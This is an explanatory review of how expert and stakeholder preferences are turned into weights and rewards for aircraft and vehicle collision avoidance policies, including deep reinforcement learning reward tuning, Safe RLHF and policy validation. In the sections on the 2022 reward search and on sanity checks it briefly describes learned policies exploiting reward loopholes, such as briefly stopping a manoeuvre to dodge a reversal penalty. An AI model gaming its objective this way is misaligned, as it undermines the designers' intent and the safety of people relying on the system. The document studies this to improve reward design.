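Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021), in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, designed five policies for simulated self-driving cars and ran them on an empty road, among cones and among other cars. Fifty people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, compared all ten pairs of policies. For each pair, they said separately which car was less aggressive, more predictable, quicker, more conservative and less likely to collide, and which they would rather ride in. They also rated the importance of each criterion.

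The average importance weights ranged only from 0.18 to 0.22. This could reflect the tendency to give everything similar weight, but the exact weights hardly mattered here because the same policy won under these weights, under eight other sets and in the overall comparisons.

Bhatia and colleagues then built two mixtures that chose one of the five policies at random every 18 time steps. They had set targets in advance for the share of people a policy should satisfy on each criterion. One set of targets emphasised collision risk, and the other emphasised both collision risk and aggressiveness. For each set, they calculated the mixture that would come closest to the targets against its toughest opponent. In a second round with 41 people, 66% preferred one of these mixtures to the policy that had won under every set of weights. The preferred mixture used that policy 31% of the time and the runner-up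 65%.

The reported p-value is 0.03, but either of the two mixtures could have confirmed the hypothesis. Doubling the p-value to allow for this gives 0.06, so the finding is suggestive but needs repeating. The other mixture did badly, with 71% preferring the earlier winner. The targets evidently matter as much as the weights, and Bhatia and colleagues do not settle how to choose the targets. A mixture is also an awkward solution for a collision avoidance system, because pilots need to know what the system will do.

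### Six moral attributes and 89 students

Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, used choices to estimate moral weights for automated cars. They recruited 89 people at a Dutch university and analysed the answers of 87. Each participant read 24 dilemmas and chose between two actions or letting the car do nothing. The outcomes differed in six attributes:

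- physical harm
- psychological harm
- the victim's responsibility for the danger
- how much of a full life the victim had already lived
- whether the car broke the law
- environmental damage

Physical harm had dominated people's choices in a pilot study, so Gros and colleagues never paired an outcome of death or serious injury with one of minor or no injury. Their final model gives strict priority to the less harmful group of outcomes. It uses a weighted sum only for choices within a group, with separate weights for life-threatening and milder situations.

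The models predicted 63.8% of choices between the two actions, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants often disagreed, with agreement of 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gros and colleagues argue that this disagreement isn't necessarily error, because people can legitimately hold different moral values. Yet each of their models fits one set of weights to everybody. They suggest that future work look for subgroups with different weights, which would be the natural next step before using such weights in a car.

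Some of the weights are also hard to believe. In life-threatening situations, a minor breach of traffic law lowered an action's score by 1.71, but a moderate one lowered it by only 1.24. Harm to an adult under 50 lowered it by 1.77, and harm to a child by 1.30. The standard errors of the last two figures are above 0.6, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Gros and colleagues present the work as a feasibility study, and it shows that such weights can be estimated, but not that these estimates are right.

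Many of their participants had doubts about using age to decide whom to protect, but age affected their decisions anyway. Gros and colleagues note that German law prohibits such a distinction. Eliciting preferences can therefore produce a weight that designers cannot lawfully use, so someone has to check that the attributes are lawful before any averaging begins.

### Who was asked?

Of the participants in the Dutch study, 78% were students and 98% were under 35. None was over 54, although they had to judge how much it should matter that a victim was over 80. Gros and colleagues wanted a fairly uniform group and acknowledge that its preferences may not hold for other populations. They also point out that people of similar age and education don't necessarily share moral values, and the low agreement supports this.

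Students could still reasonably speak for some of the people an automated car might hit, since about 36% of the participants mainly cycled and 19% mainly walked. They could speak much less well for older pedestrians or for people who depend on cars, as only 8% of the participants did.

The participants in the Mechanical Turk study answered as passengers, judging which car they would rather ride in. A pedestrian or another driver might prefer a different policy. Online participants can judge whether a car looks predictable, but their preferences as passengers can't measure how much risk people outside the car would accept.

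In the ACAS X comparisons, by contrast, the experts understood the system, and pilots are themselves at risk in a collision. But none of the groups that Lepird lists specifically represented passengers, who had to rely on regulators to speak for them. Passengers may not be able to judge a reversal rate, but they can have views on how much extra risk is acceptable for the sake of fewer alerts. One solution is to let experts judge the technical trade-offs and ask those at risk about the limits of acceptable risk.

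### Can a body gain by exaggerating?

Suppose the regulator's true safety weight is 0.7 and the pilots' is 0.3. The average is 0.5, so B wins. If the regulator claims 0.9, the average rises to 0.6 and A wins. The pilots can reply by claiming 0.1, which brings the average back to 0.5, so B wins again. The designers now believe that the two bodies are twice as far apart as they are.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, with three or more possible winners, voters can sometimes gain by giving a false ranking under any voting rule that doesn't use chance or let one voter decide the outcome. The two-metric case is again an exception, because the designers can use the middle weight instead of the average. If three bodies want weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, the middle weight stays at 0.6 even if the third body claims 1. Either of the outer two bodies can move the result only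 by claiming a weight on the other side of 0.6, which pushes the result further from what it wants.

Stakeholders find it harder to exaggerate crudely when they compare real policies. They can easily give safety 100 points out of 100, but telling colleagues that they would accept thousands of extra alerts to prevent a single NMAC is more embarrassing. A stakeholder who makes up answers along the way may also contradict themselves, especially with twelve metrics.

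A body can misreport its preferences without contradicting itself by choosing false weights in advance and using a spreadsheet to work out each answer from them. Its answers would then be more consistent than an honest expert's, so consistency checks would not catch it. Misreporting is even easier when bodies are shown a short list of finished policies, as the ACAS X bodies were, because a body can pick the policy it wants and say that it beats all the others. There is no evidence that any of those bodies answered strategically, but their individual answers aren't public.

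Designers can reduce the temptation by collecting each body's answers before it sees anyone else's, asking for reasons, and publishing the answers and reasons under the body's name. However, a pilot association may be less willing to admit that it would accept a few more NMACs in exchange for fewer alerts if its members and the press can read the answer.

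## What changes when the policy is learned by deep reinforcement learning?

ACAS X's designers can exactly reproduce any policy that experts compare, because dynamic programming always produces the same table from the same cost parameters. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, a formula with a very large number of values that the computer adjusts by trial and error in simulated encounters. The starting values and the sampled encounters are random, so two training runs with identical rewards can produce different policies.

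One reason to accept this is that a network needs less memory than a table. ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for large uncrewed aircraft, can advise turns as well as climbs and descents. A single table for all these manoeuvres would take up terabytes, so ACAS Xu has separate tables for horizontal and vertical manoeuvres. A network can choose both together.

For each situation $s$ and action $a$, the network estimates the total reward $Q(s,a)$ that will follow. After each simulated step, the computer compares this estimate with the reward $r$ it received plus the best estimate for the next situation $s'$. It then adjusts the network to reduce

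$$\big(r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)^2$$

Deep reinforcement learning follows the same logic as dynamic programming, with rewards instead of costs. The computer trains only on situations that come up in the simulations, rather than working through every state, and adjusting the estimate for one situation also changes the estimates for others.

### A search over rewards in 2022

An early network of this kind performed worse than the tables, partly because nobody had properly optimised its rewards. In *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System*, Cone, Owen and colleagues (2022) used the surrogate search tool from Lepird's thesis to try to improve the network.

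They fixed the penalty for an NMAC at 1 and let the search vary the penalties for alerting, for reversing a manoeuvre and for ending an alert. The penalty for ending an alert is there because the network could otherwise avoid the reversal penalty by stopping a manoeuvre for one step and then starting the opposite one.

The search graded each policy on its rates of NMACs, alerts and reversals. The targets were the rates that ACAS Xu achieves: 0.00098, 0.195 and 0.0029. If $R$ is a metric divided by its target, its score is

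$$S = \frac{R^2}{2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

Lower scores are better. A metric scores 0 when it meets its target and 1.5 at twice the target, but only −0.375 at half the target and never less than −0.5. A policy therefore can't make up for a bad miss on one metric by doing very well on another.

Cone and colleagues chose the metric weights themselves: 0.05 for NMACs, 0.80 for alerts and 0.15 for reversals. At the targets, these weights make one NMAC count as much as about 12 alerts. The pilots in the earlier example put only a tenth of the weight on safety, yet their weights made one NMAC count as much as 740 alerts.

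The weights were meant to guide the search, though, not to express a judgement about safety. Many of the trained networks kept NMACs down by alerting in nearly every encounter, and the large weight on alerts steered the search away from those networks. Cone and colleagues kept changing the weights as they saw which policies ranked highest. This is a reasonable way to run a search, but weights chosen this way shouldn't be mistaken for the designers' values.

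The result also shows that metric weights and cost parameters can differ widely. Alerts had 80% of the metric weight, yet the best setting cut the alert penalty in the reward to about a fourteenth of its default.

### Three policies from one reward

Because training is random, Cone and colleagues trained three networks for each setting and graded only the best. Training took six hours. They then simulated each network on 50,000 encounters, half of which would have ended in an NMAC if the aircraft had done nothing. After 147 rounds, these were the five best settings:

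| Setting | Alert rate, run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Score of the best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 27% | 22% | 19% | 1.49 |
| 52 | 19% | 92% | 32% | 1.86 |
| 124 | 42% | 100% | 100% | 1.90 |
| 139 | 17% | 19% | 18% | 1.97 |
| 138 | 22% | 19% | 21% | 2.03 |

Two of the three networks from setting 124 alerted in almost every encounter, but the setting's score reflects only the third. Raising the weight on NMACs slightly, to above about 0.09, and lowering the weight on alerts by the same amount would have put setting 124 ahead of the other four.

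The randomness also misled the search. The surrogate models in Smith's and Lepird's work treat the score of a simulated setting as known. Here, retraining with the same setting could give a very different score. The search kept returning to unstable settings because it treated this variation as a reason to explore further. Cone and colleagues eventually overrode some of its choices by hand, picking settings on a line between two good ones or close to a single good one.

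They excluded settings 52 and 124 as unstable and chose 46, which had the lowest NMAC and reversal rates of the remaining three. Stability had in effect become a fourth criterion, but it had no weight. Settings 139 and 138 were steadier than 46, so the final choice gave up some stability for better results on the other metrics. A trained network is as fixed as a table, and experts can compare two of them in the usual way. But their answers may not hold for new networks trained on the same rewards.

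For the final test, Cone and colleagues restored a look-ahead feature that they had removed to save time:

| | NMAC rate | Alert rate | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with default rewards | 0.0062 | 0.160 | 0.0187 |
| Network with tuned rewards | 0.0024 | 0.216 | 0.0047 |
| ACAS Xu | 0.00098 | 0.195 | 0.0029 |

Tuning reduced NMACs by 61% and reversals by 75%, while alerts rose by 35%. The tuned network still did worse than ACAS Xu on all three metrics, with 2.4 times as many NMACs, so no positive weights would favour it. The test also used the same encounters as the tuning, which may have flattered the tuned network. (The published rates can't be simple shares of those encounters, because a system that alerts in a fifth of them couldn't prevent nearly all the NMACs in half of them. Cone and colleagues presumably adjusted the rates to represent ordinary traffic, but they don't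 explain how.)

### What the metrics left out

Plots of the tuned network's decisions revealed a fault that none of the three metrics measured. When another aircraft was 10,000 feet straight ahead, the network selected a simultaneous right turn and descent for its own aircraft. The designers would have preferred a single manoeuvre first, and a second only if that failed. The tuned network combined manoeuvres more often than the untuned one, and Cone and colleagues think these combinations probably contributed to its better safety.

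The reward had no penalty for combining manoeuvres, so nothing in the search discouraged it. The suggested fix is to add one. Table-based policies can have the same kind of gap, as the reviewers of ACAS X found with reversals. A network, though, leaves more scope for unexpected behaviour, because designers can't list its decisions for every state.

Without avoidance, about 40% of the training encounters would have ended in an NMAC, far more than in real traffic. Cone and colleagues suspect that this made many networks overcautious. If so, some of the excess alerts came from the choice of training encounters, and changing the weights was an indirect way to correct for them.

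### Comparing two behaviours under given weights

A network can also take the weights as an input, so designers can train one network that changes its behaviour with the weights instead of a new network for every set. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train such a network from comparisons. A judge sees two short stretches of behaviour and a set of weights, and says which stretch is better under those weights or that neither is.

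A second network, the reward model, learns to predict a separate reward for each objective. If $\hat R_i(x)$ is the predicted total reward of behaviour $x$ on objective $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight the judge was given, then

$$P(x \text{ preferred to } y \mid w) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-\sum_i w_i\,[\hat R_i(x)-\hat R_i(y)]\big)}$$

This is the logistic model from before, except that the weights are now part of the question and the rewards are unknown.

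During training, the policy acts in the simulator, and the computer stores what happens. At regular intervals, the computer draws 300 pairs of stored behaviours and ten sets of weights, and the judge compares every pair under every set. The computer updates the reward model with these 3,000 comparisons and recalculates the rewards for all the stored data. The policy then learns from the recalculated rewards.

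Mu and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks, with five training runs each. They compared it with a version of the same learning method that received the true rewards:

| Task | Objectives | Result compared with true rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine treasure hunt | treasure, time | similar average utility |
| Choosing fruit | six nutrients | similar average utility, better coverage of the front |
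| Gathering gold and gems | gold, gems, survival | utility close to the best possible, poorer coverage |
| Energy storage | electricity cost, battery wear | better average utility, similar coverage |
| Highway driving | speed, lane position, collisions | better on both |

Average utility is the mean score over randomly drawn weights. Coverage, or *hypervolume*, measures how much of the space of possible outcomes is matched or beaten on every metric by at least one of the policies.

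Where comparisons worked better than the true rewards, they may have made training easier. They can't have contained more information about what was wanted, because the judge was a program that calculated every answer from those same rewards. On the highway, the version trained on true rewards improved, then got much worse and recovered slowly. Mu and colleagues suggest that it had first learned to drive fast and then had to relearn after collisions.

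The program answered without mistakes or fatigue. A person would need almost 19 hours to give one round of 3,000 answers at the pace Katz and colleagues assumed for their landing plots.

The questions are also hard for people to answer. An expert asked which of two flights is better, with a weight of 0.7 on safety and 0.3 on alerts, has to know the scale of each objective, score both flights on each one and calculate the weighted sums. Drago and colleagues make a similar objection. An analyst with measured rates could answer, but a spreadsheet could do it faster, and the answer would add no new judgement.

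People can compare two flights when all the weight is on one objective, because the question is then "which flight is safer?" or "which flight has fewer needless alerts?". Mu and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, such questions are enough to find the whole Pareto front, including any non-convex parts, because the answers show when one policy is better on every objective. Their proof compares every pair of policies, which wouldn't be feasible in a large search. In practice, experts could judge each objective separately, and a program could combine their answers for any weights.

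Mu and colleagues point out that an operator could change the weights while the system is running, for example to put more weight on safety in bad weather. This is attractive for energy storage, but for collision avoidance a regulator would have to approve a family of policies instead of one.

### Can comparisons reveal the separate objectives?

If experts only say which behaviour they prefer overall, their answers can reveal a combined score but not the objectives behind it. Drago and colleagues show how much it helps to let experts also answer "incomparable". In their model, a clear preference depends on the sum of the differences between two behaviours across all objectives. Experts are more likely to answer "incomparable" when those differences vary more between objectives.

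| Gain of one behaviour over the other, by objective | Sum | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3, −1 | 2 | 2 |
| −1, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3, 0, 0 | 3 | 1.41 |
| −1, 2, 2 | 3 | 1.41 |

If experts couldn't answer "incomparable", the first three rows would all produce the same answers, because only the sum would count. Allowing that answer distinguishes the first row from the other two, which still produce the same answers as each other. With two objectives, a computer can therefore recover the objectives but can't tell which is which. It also can't recover how strongly they conflict, because a sensitive expert facing a mild conflict gives the same answers as a less sensitive expert facing a severe one.

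With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of objectives fit equally well. In the last two rows, an improvement in one objective looks the same as a loss in that objective and a gain in the other two. More answers don't help tell these cases apart, because the model gives both the same probabilities.

This does no harm while the objectives keep equal weights in the learned model, because the combined score is correct, but it matters when the weights have to change. Suppose the learned objectives relate to the true ones as in the last two rows, and a regulator asks for more weight on the first objective. The designers raise its learned weight from a third to 0.6 and lower the other two to 0.2, which reduces the true weight on the first objective to about 0.07. If they raise the learned weight above two thirds, the true weight becomes negative, and training rewards the policy for making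 that objective worse.

The result comes from one model of how experts answer, though Drago and colleagues conjecture that a similar limit applies to any model with these four answers. It also applies only when the computer has to learn the objectives themselves. In ACAS X, the simulator measures NMACs, alerts and reversals directly, so the computer has to learn only the weights from the experts' comparisons. Designers who expect to revise the weights should therefore use measured metrics wherever they can, and ask about each remaining objective separately.

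### A limit on harm in language models

In *Safe RLHF* (2023), a paper on training language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), Josef Dai and colleagues asked people which of two answers was more helpful and, separately, which was more harmful. Nobody had to decide how much helpfulness was worth a given amount of harm.

The answers train two models, one that scores helpfulness and one that scores harm. People also label each answer as safe or unsafe, which gives the harm score a meaningful zero that comparisons alone can't provide. The language model then learns to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score below a limit. In effect, training maximises

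$$\text{helpfulness} - \lambda \times \text{harm}$$

and adjusts $\lambda$ along the way. If average harm is above the limit, $\lambda$ rises, so harm counts for more. If it is below, $\lambda$ falls.

The designers choose the limit, and training finds the multiplier $\lambda$, which is the weight that enforces it. If training works well, the final value of $\lambda$ shows roughly how much helpfulness the model would lose if the limit were slightly stricter, and the people who set the limit should see that figure. If those people change their minds, the designers can keep both scoring models and retrain the language model with a new limit. However, a limit on average harm can still allow a few very harmful answers if the others are harmless enough.

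### Optimising preferences without a score

Experts' preferences may not fit any score. Say an expert, or a committee, always prefers the policy that is better on two of three metrics:

| | NMACs | Alerts | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P | best | middle | worst |
| Policy Q | worst | best | middle |
| Policy R | middle | worst | best |

Q beats P on alerts and reversals, R beats Q on NMACs and reversals, and P beats R on NMACs and alerts. Preferring whichever policy wins on more metrics therefore produces a cycle, which no score can represent.

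Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, optimise such preferences directly. Their method compares moments, each consisting of a situation and an action. $M(z,z')$ is the strength of the preference for moment $z$ over moment $z'$, and is negative if $z'$ is better. If $x_\pi(z)$ is the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in moment $z$, then $\pi$ is optimal when

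$$\sum_{z,z'} x_\pi(z)\,x_{\pi'}(z')\,M(z,z') \ge 0 \quad\text{for every other policy } \pi'$$

In other words, no other policy is preferable to it on average. If $M$ is the difference between two ordinary rewards, finding such a policy is the same as maximising the reward.

Under standard conditions, such a policy provably exists and only needs to depend on the current situation, not the whole history. A linear program can find it exactly. With 1,000 situations and three actions, the program needs only 4,001 variables, even though there are $3^{1000}$ policies that never choose at random.

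*Hedged Policy Iteration* is an algorithm for larger problems. It measures how often the current policy reaches each moment and compares each moment with a random one from the policy's own behaviour. It then makes actions that lead to preferable moments more likely. After many rounds, it returns a policy that matches the average behaviour over all rounds. The guaranteed error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

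Colaço Carr and colleagues tested two versions against an earlier method, Self-Play Preference Optimization, on 13 simulated robot tasks. Eleven of the tasks had an ordinary reward, which the researchers converted into preferences. On these, one version learned clearly more efficiently than the earlier method in seven tasks and clearly less efficiently in one. The other version was clearly more efficient in six and clearly less efficient in one. Both versions were more efficient on the other two tasks, which had circular preferences. The advantage largely persisted when the algorithms had to learn the preferences from 100,000 comparisons, though a program also supplied those comparisons.

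The eleven ordinary tasks test how fast the policy learns, but not the benefit of learning without a score. The two tasks with circular preferences show what optimal behaviour looks like under such preferences. In one, height is preferred to speed, speed to stability and stability to height for a walking robot, and the best policy spends a third of its time on each. That is a fair response to circular preferences, but pilots are unlikely to want a collision avoidance system that changes its priorities like this.

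Rare disasters are a more serious problem. Suppose an expert compares one random encounter under policy A from the earlier examples with one under policy B, and only says which is better. B gains 16 percentage points from fewer alerts and loses 0.002 points from its extra NMACs, so it wins easily. If every preference has the same strength, an NMAC counts for no more than an alert.

The formula allows preferences of different strengths, so the expert could say that a near mid-air collision (NMAC) is far worse than an alert. To reverse the result, they would have to rate an NMAC as about 8,000 times worse. A method that doesn't need a single score can still require the expert to say how many alerts are as bad as one NMAC.

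## How can one check that the optimised policy matches the judgements?

However the experts' judgements entered the search, designers can check whether the optimised policy reflects them. They can test whether the weights predict answers the experts haven't yet given, whether the experts prefer the new policy to the old one, and whether the policy behaves in flight as it did in simulation.

A policy can pass one of these checks and fail the others. The weights may predict an expert's answers perfectly even if the search has found nothing better than the old policy. Experts may also prefer a policy for its low simulated rate of near mid-air collisions (NMACs) when the true rate is higher.

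### Do the weights predict new answers?

Designers should set aside some of the stakeholders' comparisons before fitting the weights, then count how many of those the fitted weights predict correctly. This check is needed because an algorithm with twelve weights can reproduce a handful of comparisons even if it hasn't learned the stakeholders' preferences.

If there are only a few policies, setting aside random pairs isn't enough, because someone who knows that an expert prefers A to B and B to C can guess that the expert prefers A to C without using any weights. Setting aside a whole policy and all its comparisons is a better test. Asking experts about policies that the search finds later is better still, since the weights will have to rank those.

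The new weights should predict more answers than both the old weights and a simple rule such as "choose the policy with fewer NMACs". If they don't, the elicitation has added nothing. Small samples can reveal only large failures. For example, if the weights predict 15 of 20 answers, guessing would do as well only 2% of the time, but the true success rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%.

Designers can also check the probability that Lepird's model gives for each answer. When the model gives one policy a 74% chance of being preferred, experts should choose that policy about three quarters of the time. If they choose it only 55% of the time, the model is overconfident and a few answers will have moved the weights too far.

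### Measuring agreement between two rankings

The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* measures how closely the ranking implied by a score matches a person's ranking. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, define it as

$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs that the score and the person rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ counts pairs that are tied only in the score, and $Y_0$ counts pairs that only the person considers equal. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

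Suppose an expert ranks the four policies from the earlier examples A, C, B, D, from best to worst:

| Safety weight | Ranking by score | Pairs in agreement | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | A, C, B, D | 6 of 6 | 1 |
| 0.5 | B, A, C, D | 4 of 6 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | D, B, C, A | 0 of 6 | −1 |

If the expert considered B and C equally good, the coefficient for a safety weight of 0.9 would fall to 0.91. When there are no ties, the coefficient is twice the share of pairs that agree, minus 1. The 76% match between controllers' choices and Chang and colleagues' weighted product is therefore equivalent to a coefficient of 0.52.

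A coefficient of 1 doesn't show that the weights are exactly right, because every safety weight above about 0.68 produces the expert's ranking. One NMAC could be worth 15,000 alerts or a million. The coefficient also counts all disagreements equally, so ranking B above C, a minor mistake, counts as much as ranking D above B, which means accepting more than three times as many NMACs. Designers of a safety system should therefore look at the individual disagreements as well as the coefficient.

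The comparisons can include gambles, which show how much risk a score allows. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a driving reward gives 10 points for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time averages 4 points, so the reward ranks it above the parked car. A person would probably prefer the parked car. The reward's ranking matches the person's on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is 0.67, which seems high for a reward that ranks crashing on one trip in ten above staying parked.

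The behaviours in each compared pair should also start from the same distribution of situations. Programmers often add rewards for partial progress to speed up learning, and one standard way of doing this, *potential-based shaping*, doesn't change which policy is best. Muslimani and colleagues prove that it can't change the coefficient either, provided that the starting distributions match. For a collision avoidance system, that means simulating both policies on the same encounters.

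### Does the coefficient help people choose rewards?

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people who work with reinforcement learning. The participants chose between pairs of reward functions for a simulated creature that has to find food and water on a small grid, and they could see an expert's ranking of 12 sample runs. Without the coefficient, they chose the reward that trained better policies 65% of the time, and more than half of them did no better than guessing. With it, they chose that reward 93% of the time, and their average workload rating fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale.

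However, the researchers generated the "expert" ranking with a formula based on the time the creature spent without hunger, and they used the same measure to decide which rewards were better. The study shows that people can make good use of the coefficient when the ranking behind it is correct, but real experts may rank less reliably.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) used a person's judgements instead. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of video clips of a simulated lunar landing. Eleven practitioners saw 15 of these comparisons and tried to match them by tuning the reward's eight weights. Six saw the coefficient after each change, while the other five saw only each clip's score. Policies trained with the first group's weights landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the second group. The first group also reported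 a 30% lower workload.

This result could easily have been different. With five people and an average of 0.20, the reported standard error of 0.20 is possible only if one person's weights worked almost every time and the other four people's hardly ever did. If the weights of one more person had worked as reliably, the average would have doubled.

Tuning was laborious even with the coefficient, taking 44 changes on average, so the researchers also had a computer fit the reward by maximising a smooth version of the coefficient. On three simulated tasks, this matched or beat the standard fitting method. But designers who fit weights this way need new comparisons to check them, because a high coefficient on the comparisons used for fitting only shows that the fitting worked.

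### Sanity checks on the score

Some faults in a score can be found without asking experts more questions. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* proposes eight sanity checks and applies them to 19 publications. One of these checks is the test described earlier with parked and crashed cars, which shows how much risk a reward allows.

A collision avoidance system that is switched off is the equivalent of a parked car. It never alerts, so only NMACs count against its score. With equal weights and the usual targets, switching the system off scores better than policy A unless A would prevent at least 59% of the NMACs. With a safety weight of 0.9, A has to prevent only 14%. Experts may find these percentages easier to judge than the weights.

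Designers should also check whether two metrics count the same harm twice, and whether the policy could improve its score in a way nobody wants, such as by briefly stopping a manoeuvre to avoid a reversal penalty.

Loopholes like this are hard to find by hand. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it impractical to check a driving reward manually for every behaviour it might accidentally encourage. The review found no other comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards, and suggests starting from programs that automatically generate critical scenarios.

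*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) explains how such programs work. The designers first write down a property that must always hold, such as no NMAC occurring. The program then varies the disturbances in the simulation to search for cases that violate this property, using the smallest distance between the aircraft as a guide. It can also search for the most probable failure, which is often more useful than an unlikely one.

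### Do the experts prefer the new policy?

A fair test needs the best policies from two searches of equal length, one with the old weights and one with the new. Lepird's branching trial could have provided such a pair. Experts, including some who didn't help set the weights, should compare the two policies without knowing which is which, and should be able to reject both. The new policy fails if the experts prefer the old one, see no worthwhile difference, or wouldn't want either in service. Approval of a single policy, such as the sponsors gave ACAS X, rules out only the last of these failures.

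*User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems* (Stroeve, Tanevska et al., 2026) shows how a system can lose such a comparison for reasons unrelated to its weights. Researchers from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) and Uppsala University showed nine professional drone pilots videos of ACAS Xu and an alternative system. Well before a collision is imminent, ACAS Xu marks bands of headings to avoid, and the pilot chooses a safe one. The alternative has access to both aircraft's planned routes and proposes a complete new route.

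Eight of the nine pilots preferred the proposed route, and one had no preference. If those eight had chosen at random, the chance of them all agreeing would have been 1 in 128. The pilots also rated the alternative higher for competence and trust.

The videos favoured the alternative, though. They covered only two encounters, with paths crossing at 90 and 45 degrees. The simulated pilot always turned to the nearest heading outside the ACAS Xu bands and turned back as soon as the bands allowed it. This made the aircraft zigzag, and in the 45-degree encounter it ended up flying alongside the other aircraft without getting past. Several participants said they would have turned the other way and passed behind, but they were only watching and couldn't try this. Stroeve and colleagues acknowledge that ACAS Xu may do better in other encounters. NLR had also developed the alternative, although the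 pilots weren't told about either system's background.

No choice of weights would have made ACAS Xu propose a route, because it doesn't take planned routes as an input. Designers who compare only policies from their own search will miss preferences for features that the search can't produce, such as proposed routes. They should include at least one different kind of system in the comparison, even if it is only a mock-up.

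### Obeying an alert isn't approving of it

Flight tests can show whether pilots follow a system's advice, but pilots may follow advice they dislike. *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr* (Rorie and Smith) reports NASA's first flight test of ACAS Xr, the version for helicopters and similar aircraft, in October 2023. Two NASA pilots took turns in a helicopter with the system on board, while a second helicopter flew towards them on planned paths. The system issued resolution advisories (RAs) in 22 of the 32 completed encounters. In many of those 22, the helicopter carried out the RA automatically unless the pilot intervened.

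The pilots never overrode an RA, but they found the guidance unacceptable in three encounters. In one, the system commanded a 122-degree turn that took the helicopter in the same direction as the other aircraft. In the other two, it commanded a climb, then a level-off, then another climb. The pilots thought the aircraft were still too close to level off, and the switching made the system seem unreliable to them.

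In an earlier simulator study, pilots failed to comply with up to 40% of RAs, most often because of nearby terrain. The flight test stayed above 1,500 feet, so terrain couldn't cause a problem. Rorie and Smith add that the pilots could see the other aircraft and knew it was a test, which may have made them more willing to let the system continue. Even without these differences, zero overrides in 22 RAs would be consistent with a true override rate of up to about 13%. Testers should therefore ask pilots about acceptability after every encounter, and record both the answer and what the pilot did.

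### Does the policy behave the same way in the world?

Before a flight test, designers should write down the alert rate, reversal rate and response times they expect, and how large a difference would be too much. They can't check the NMAC rate in the same way. Under policy A, they would expect one NMAC in 20,000 encounters, and they could not deliberately fly that many close encounters. They can instead check the assumptions the simulator uses to calculate the rate.

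One of these assumptions, in the ACAS X designs, is that pilots begin to respond to a first RA within five seconds. In the ACAS Xr test, pilots responding manually took two seconds on average at cruising speed under the settings for onboard pilots, but about seven at low speed, when they were busier. These averages come from only two and three responses, but they suggest that designers should rerun the simulation with slower pilot responses at low speed.

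Simulation results also depend on the errors in an aircraft's instruments and how the simulator handles them. Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* examines a common shortcut, in which analysts simulate each encounter with perfect altimeters and then add a random error to the final vertical distance. This shortcut misses the way an altimeter error can change the system's instructions to the pilot. In one ACAS Xa encounter where only one pilot responded, the aircraft missed each other by 1,376 feet with perfect instruments. With realistic errors, the system sometimes instructed that pilot to descend faster instead of reversing to a climb, and a near mid-air collision (NMAC) followed.

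Stroeve compared the shortcut with simulations that included the altimeter errors throughout:

| Encounters | Increase in estimated NMACs, TCAS II | Increase, ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Straight paths | 0% | 0% |
| Horizontal turns | 5.6% | 63% |
| Changes of vertical rate | 8.0% | 20% |
| Both | 5.8% | 10% |

With perfect instruments and standard pilot responses, ACAS Xa did considerably better than TCAS II in most types of encounter where NMACs occurred, so these percentages don't mean that it is less safe. But its designers tuned it in simulations that used the shortcut, and Stroeve suggests that they may have fitted it too closely to those simulations. This explanation is plausible but unproven. The table can't be used to infer an overall error, because the encounters weren't weighted by how often they occur in real traffic.

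An error of this size could still reverse a choice between policies. Suppose the true NMAC rates of policies A and B are both 63% higher than the simulator's estimates. Moving from A to B then saves about 4,900 alerts for each extra NMAC, instead of 8,000. Someone who thinks one NMAC is as bad as 6,700 alerts would choose B on the simulator's figures but A on the true ones. Weights that matched this person's preferences exactly would therefore still lead to the wrong policy.

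Differences in pilot response had an even larger effect than altimeter errors, and usually mattered more than the choice between TCAS II and ACAS Xa. In one encounter, the aircraft missed each other by 450 feet when one pilot ignored the RA, but had an NMAC when that pilot responded slowly. ACAS Xu is harder to simulate because pilots can choose among many headings. The drone pilots' comments suggest that many of them would not behave like the simulated pilot, so a policy tuned for that pilot may not suit them.

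Stroeve argues that tests for approval must therefore use different models from those used in tuning, including different models of pilots and instruments. Running more encounters through the same simulation would make the results more precise but would not correct errors in its models. *Policy Validation*, a textbook chapter, recommends optimising with a simple model and testing with a more detailed one. In its example, a collision avoidance policy designed for aircraft that can accelerate vertically at 1 m/s² does badly in some situations if they can manage only 0.25 m/s².

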